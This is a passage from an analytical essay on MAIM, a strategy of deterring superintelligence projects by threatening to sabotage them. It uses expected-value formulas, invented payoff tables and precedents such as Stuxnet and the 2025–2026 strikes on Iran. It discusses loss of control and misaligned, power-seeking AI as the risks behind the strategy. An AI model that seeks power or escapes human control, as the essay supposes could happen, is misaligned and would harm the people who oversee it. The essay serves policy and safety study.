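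Neither Tan's model nor that of Abraham and colleagues includes sabotage. In Tan's model, states can only deploy or wait, and in a repeated version of the RAND game, countries punish acceleration by accelerating too. Sabotage would matter in both models because its damage falls on the state that races, so it does not cancel out. Tan shows a similar effect with a deposit that developers would lose if they deployed AI without a safety certificate. AGI would then have to be worth more before anyone rushed to deploy it, and *K* has the same effect in the formula above. But Tan warns that a state might accept the penalty if losing the race meant losing control of its own future.

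Much therefore depends on whether the rival is racing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that no actor is certain to race and that a state which starts racing makes its rival more likely to race too. In the paper's illustrative payoff table, a state gets 3 if it races alone or if both states hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the rival races. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer to cooperate if they could trust each other to do the same. As recently as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

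A state that trusts this judgement has a much higher *R* than the −50 in the table. Other policies could raise *R* too. Reassurance of the kind Patell and Guest discuss would make falling behind less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller, like Mazarr, want to make AI infrastructure more resilient. A state that can withstand attacks has less to fear from a rival's lead, which raises *R*, but its own AI projects are also harder to sabotage, which lowers *p* and is a drawback for MAIM.

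### Can MAIM help without stopping the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND sentence about equal costs and a similar complaint from Abecassis. They reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. They assume for argument's sake that a rival will pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences, and describe what threats of sabotage could still achieve.

One effect of threatening sabotage is to steer the rival toward safer methods. If other states threaten severe sabotage only against an intelligence recursion, *p* is high for a recursion and lower for slower research under closer human supervision. In the earlier example, the recursion was worth 5.5. A slower route with a smaller prize of 60 and an even chance of sabotage would be worth 27.5, so the rival would take it and still pursue superintelligence. This works well for states that mainly fear a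 loss of control. It does less for those that fear domination, since a rival that proceeds carefully could still end up far more powerful than they are.

Threats also make the rival divert money and effort from research to hardening datacenters, even if nobody carries them out. The original formula leaves out this diversion, and Delaney notes that the time hardening takes could let China catch up. But hardening also lowers *p*, and when the prize is large, that can easily be worth the expense. In the example, spending 8 on hardening would reduce the value of the attempt from 5.5 to −2.5 if it had no effect on sabotage. If it cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90% to 80%, the attempt would be worth 8, more than without hardening.

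Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a rival that hardened its project would expose its intentions and justify stronger measures, which would raise both *p* and *K*, although hardening remains an ambiguous signal. They do not believe that in practice a state would bid for dominance at all costs if it expected such a robust response. That amounts to saying that *K* would be large enough, which depends on whether the other states, which have their own fears of escalation, would respond that strongly.

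The most promising reply to the objection concerns *R*. *Against racing to AGI* does not count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence slows a state's own AI development along with its rival's. Under such a regime, a state can hold back without its rival winning. In the table, *R* would move from −50 back toward −5, where a modest punishment is enough. Both sides would also have more time to work on safety.

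The slowdown has to be mutual, though. Delaney expects that if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a milder possibility, in which the threat of sabotage alone leads countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects, but warns that they could still build misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people want.

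*Against racing to AGI* also expects the slowdown to be temporary. Better algorithms, hardware and methods for training AI across many locations would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without enormous datacenters. *p* would fall as targets became smaller and more scattered. The paper also argues that deterrence might encourage governments to build AI systems meant to prevail over an adversary, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. It is unsure how large this effect would be, since governments would probably want AI that favoured them anyway.

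Hendrycks and Khoja hope to use the extra time to reach verified agreements. They argue that wary states would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and that deterrence pressures them to build one. Verification would raise *p*, because a state could not easily hide a recursion, and it would raise *R*, because a state could check that its rival was also holding back. Abraham and colleagues support the second point. In all the games they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so credible evidence of restraint makes cooperation easier to sustain.

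Tan is less optimistic about the final stage. Reliable monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, but a lagging state that learned its rival was about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system of its own rather than lose. Tan would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the benefits. If the state that came second received half the benefits, neither state would gain by deploying first. Abecassis also sees promise in combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that the benefits will be shared. Sharing raises *R* directly, without requiring anyone to attack.

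## Would a state carry out the threat against a rival that has attacked no one?

All these calculations assume that rivals would carry out the sabotage they threaten. A builder that doubts this has much less reason to stop. It has grounds for doubt, because the saboteur would be starting a fight with a country that has attacked nobody.

After a nuclear attack, the victim's leaders know what has happened, and they can no longer keep the peace by holding back. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that some retaliatory threats need no special demonstration of commitment, because carrying them out after an attack is simply in the victim's interest. A government considering sabotage is still at peace and would risk that peace by acting. It would also have to explain why it had attacked what most people regard as ordinary research.

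In one respect, though, a threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage might prevent the harm altogether, while retaliation cannot bring back a destroyed city. A state therefore has a practical reason to carry out the sabotage, which it must weigh against the danger of doing so.

Let *q* be the chance, in the saboteur's judgement, that the project would ruin it if left alone, and *H* the harm it would then suffer. As before, *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds. Let *e* be the chance that the target responds with war, and *W* the cost of that war. On average, sabotage is worthwhile if

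*pqH* > *eW*.

In the invented examples below, *H* is 100 and *W* is 200.

| Attack | *q* | *p* | *e* | Harm averted | Cost of war | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 40% | 10% | 1% | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Missile strikes | 40% | 60% | 20% | 24 | 40 | No |
| Missile strikes, better evidence | 90% | 60% | 20% | 54 | 40 | Yes |

With these numbers, a government would have to be more than two-thirds sure of the danger before it launched missiles. It would launch the cyberattack on much weaker evidence, but the threats that are easiest to believe tend to deter least. A one-in-ten chance of the project failing would hardly worry a builder that, in the earlier example, went ahead when sabotage worked nine times in ten.

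### Norms, evidence and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the world treats AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on datacenters as unacceptable. They argue that for MAIM to work, governments would have to start seeing large training runs or large datacenters as acts of war. Until they do, a saboteur looks like the aggressor, so the target can more easily justify retaliating, which raises *e* in the formula.

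A state would also need strong evidence before carrying out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney think a government would have to be highly confident that superintelligence brings decisive military power, especially if its own AI was not far behind. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He adds that waiting for better evidence is dangerous, because a rival that reached superintelligence in the meantime could block the attack. The state might therefore have to act while its evidence was still weak.

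Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could do enough damage. He counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and thinks neither country could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that China seems to have no way of launching its long-range missiles so that the United States would know they were not nuclear. A strike that China meant to be limited could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

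The number of targets matters less for milder attacks, which only have to delay a project, not destroy an industry. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A state could cut off supplies without attacking the rival's territory, but the rival could keep using the chips it already had.

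Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that a rival can deter the sabotage itself. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, which they say declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders would have to consider that before attacking an American AI project, and a missile strike on a datacenter would be even riskier than a cyberattack. They might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

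This argument is much stronger for the top of the escalation ladder than for the bottom. A nuclear response to a spoiled training run would be far out of proportion, and Chinese leaders might not believe the threat. Mueller is certain that below some threshold an attacker could act with little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, although nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold is.

Sabotaging a saboteur's AI project in return might not deter it either. Mueller observes that a state losing the AI race might gladly accept an exchange in which both sides' projects suffer, because it would lose less than the leader. The leader would have to threaten something beyond the laggard's AI, and the laggard might doubt that the leader would escalate that far. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

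### Does preemption avoid the problem?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the critics by arguing that MAIM works by preemption. On this account, a saboteur needs neither a force that can survive an attack nor a way to identify an attacker.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about what the saboteur needs, but the fear of escalation is about how the target will respond. An American president can retaliate for an attack on a datacenter even if MAIM's design does not include retaliation. Calling the sabotage preemption does not change *e* or *W*. And if the threat of nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks restrains America's rivals, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it should also restrain a rival planning severe sabotage.

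They also argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a builder whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This is plausible for denial, since a ruined training run delays the builder no matter who ruined it. Anonymity also protects the saboteur. Mueller says that threats of retaliation may do little to deter a state that expects its attack to stay secret, though he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

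Anonymous sabotage makes a poor warning. The builder may blame a software fault or a criminal gang, and even if it suspects a government, it may not know which one to negotiate with. Hendrycks and Khoja want early interventions to communicate a state's rising discomfort and its willingness to go further. The builder has to know which state is responsible to understand that message, but it can then retaliate against that state.

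On norms, they reply that people adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect governments to become more alarmed about anyone building superintelligence, and more tolerant of efforts to stop them, as security experts come to understand the technology. Delaney makes a similar point and notes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, so only the more violent steps on the escalation ladder would need a new norm.

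The history of MAD shows that ideas about acceptable threats can change greatly, but they changed after the United States had destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons. Governments would have to accept MAIM before anyone had demonstrated what superintelligence could do. A reader replying to Delaney's review expects weaker AI systems to provide some of the shock that the bombings provided for MAD, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by hacking on their own. The reader also thinks norms about war between great powers are very hard to change, and recalls that the United States never followed the mathematician John von Neumann's advice to attack Moscow preventively.

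States may not need to decide at the outset whether they would launch missiles, because the small early acts of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja expect could also show resolve. Delaney agrees that such sabotage could help China in particular. China has issued many "final warnings" and done little to follow through, so American officials might take another warning for a bluff, but an actual cyberattack would be harder to dismiss.

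Still, a government that corrupts a training run shows that it is willing to do that, but gives the builder little evidence that it would bomb a datacenter, which is far more dangerous. The reader of Delaney's review puts the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%, and predicts several years of cyberattacks while both countries keep making progress. Each attack could also show the builder which weaknesses to repair.

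### Have states attacked a capability before?

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as their precedent. It is one of three useful cases in which a government attacked, or considered attacking, a capability that its rival had not yet used.

| Case | Could the target reply with nuclear weapons? | Did a threat deter it beforehand? | What did force achieve? |
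|---|---|---|---|
| China's nuclear programme, early 1960s | No, but its Soviet ally could | No | The United States did not attack |
| Stuxnet, around 2010 | No | The attackers made no open threat of it | A delay |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | No | It did not stop enrichment, but may have discouraged a bomb | Severe damage and a delay |

The Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied covert and open attacks on China's nuclear facilities, and in 1963 American diplomats sounded out the Soviet government about action against the programme. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. China tested one the following month, made with uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected.

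This is an awkward precedent for MAIM. The United States was far stronger than China and greatly feared a Chinese bomb, but still would not strike first. A defender of MAIM can answer that the United States expected to survive a small Chinese arsenal, whereas a state facing a rival's superintelligence might expect to lose its independence, which would make *H* much larger in the formula. That answer works only if the state is convinced of the danger.

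Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is better evidence that governments will strike first when they can do it in secret. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted to it. Iran replaced the centrifuges and later expanded its enrichment. The operation depended on secrecy, so it could not have deterred Iran. It shows only that covert sabotage can buy time.

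In June 2025, Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then operating, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. Yet Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes President Trump repeatedly threatening in September 2026 to strike another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain.

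Iran enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, despite years of threats. But it did not build a bomb, so the threats may have persuaded it to stop short of the last step. MAIM might have a similar partial effect, where a state develops everything it needs for an intelligence recursion but does not start one. Its rivals would then have little time to react if it changed its mind.

In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, the Israeli commentator Ben-Yishai (2026) estimated that the attacks had set the programme back three to five years. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold off dangerous projects only for some years, so by their standard a comparable delay to a superintelligence project would be a success.

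MAIM's proponents want states to use the time a strike buys to move to verification, but in Iran the strikes had the opposite effect. Reuters reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let them return to any of the bombed sites, and the agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, also dates from the day the bombing began, and that the agency cannot say how much remains or where it is. Iran may have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign,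 Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

Iran had also promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. No country has made a comparable promise about superintelligence, so a saboteur could not claim to be enforcing one. Neither China in 1964 nor Iran in 2025 could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could today. The precedents therefore support the milder steps on MAIM's escalation ladder far better than the more severe ones.

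In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely when a state was trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it was trying to prevent a rival's. MAIM relies on the second motive, because the states that are behind threaten the leader. A leader that already had AGI might expect to win such a war, while a laggard would be attacking a country that was about to become stronger. The finding concerns war, so it does not rule out frequent cyberattacks.

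### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's overall estimate of about 25%, mentioned earlier, rests on three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means the end of Communist Party rule or of China's status as a great power. Delaney gives it about 70%.
2. If so, China will take maiming actions. Delaney counts this premise as true only if they delay American AI by at least six months, and gives it about 60%.
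3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives this about 60% too.

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", and the reader quoted earlier objects that they are highly correlated. But the calculation does not require independence, because the second and third figures are conditional on the premises before them. If they were unconditional, correlation would make the product misleading.

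Delaney's 25% is the chance that China causes a six-month delay and the United States then backs down. Delaney presents it as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but the second premise already includes that delay, and the first two premises alone put its chance at 42%.

Neither figure covers the outcome MAIM's defenders would most like, in which the United States expects sabotage and never races. Delaney mentions this possibility, but China would then have no need to attack, and the second premise would be false. The product also leaves out cases where China sabotages American AI without fearing disempowerment, perhaps just to keep up.

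The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they depend on one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response, and might hold back if it thought it could stay close behind by stealing models. A war over Taiwan would make an attack more likely, since striking American AI infrastructure would seem less far-fetched once the two countries were fighting. Another reader thinks 70% is too high for the first premise, because ageing party leaders would find the danger far-fetched and Chinese technology firms would assure them that China was keeping up.

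### Deterring the saboteur instead

If threats of sabotage are hard to believe and dangerous to carry out, governments might do better to discourage sabotage. Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's programme and on AI accidents and misuse, and would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

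The most important part of the strategy is resilience. The United States would disperse, harden and partly conceal its AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity, and prepare society to cope with attacks and disruption. It would also keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to get away with a first strike. In the formula, resilience lowers *p* and retaliation raises the expected loss *eW*, and both make sabotage less attractive.

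Frelinger and Mueller reach a similar position in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. They combine resilience with capabilities to counter any AI-enabled weapons an adversary develops. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Both strategies have practical weaknesses. Mueller warns that most defences burden a country before any attack, often by slowing its own AI work, and that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Private companies may resist the expense. Hardening is also a poor deterrent to attacks that take very few resources and carry almost no risk, because an attacker may try them even if they will probably fail.

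Hendrycks and Khoja's more basic objection is that a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. They argue that states are safer if each can see and disrupt the other's project. A government that saw its rival moving datacenters into bunkers might attack before the work was finished.

Their objection treats secrecy and hardening together, while Mazarr partly separates them. He would conceal some infrastructure but also offer transparency and public assurances. Mueller thinks most measures that protect AI infrastructure are less alarming than conventional weapons because they add little power to attack. But he accepts that a country cannot maximise both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

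Whether resilience reassures a rival depends largely on what the rival fears. If it fears an attack on its own AI projects, resilience should make it calmer. If it fears domination, keeping pace in AI and having weapons that would survive an attack might reassure it. Resilience offers less to a government that fears its rival will lose control of a superintelligence. Better cybersecurity and disaster planning could limit the damage from smaller accidents, but that government would still want a way to stop its rival's project, and hardening the project would make that more difficult.
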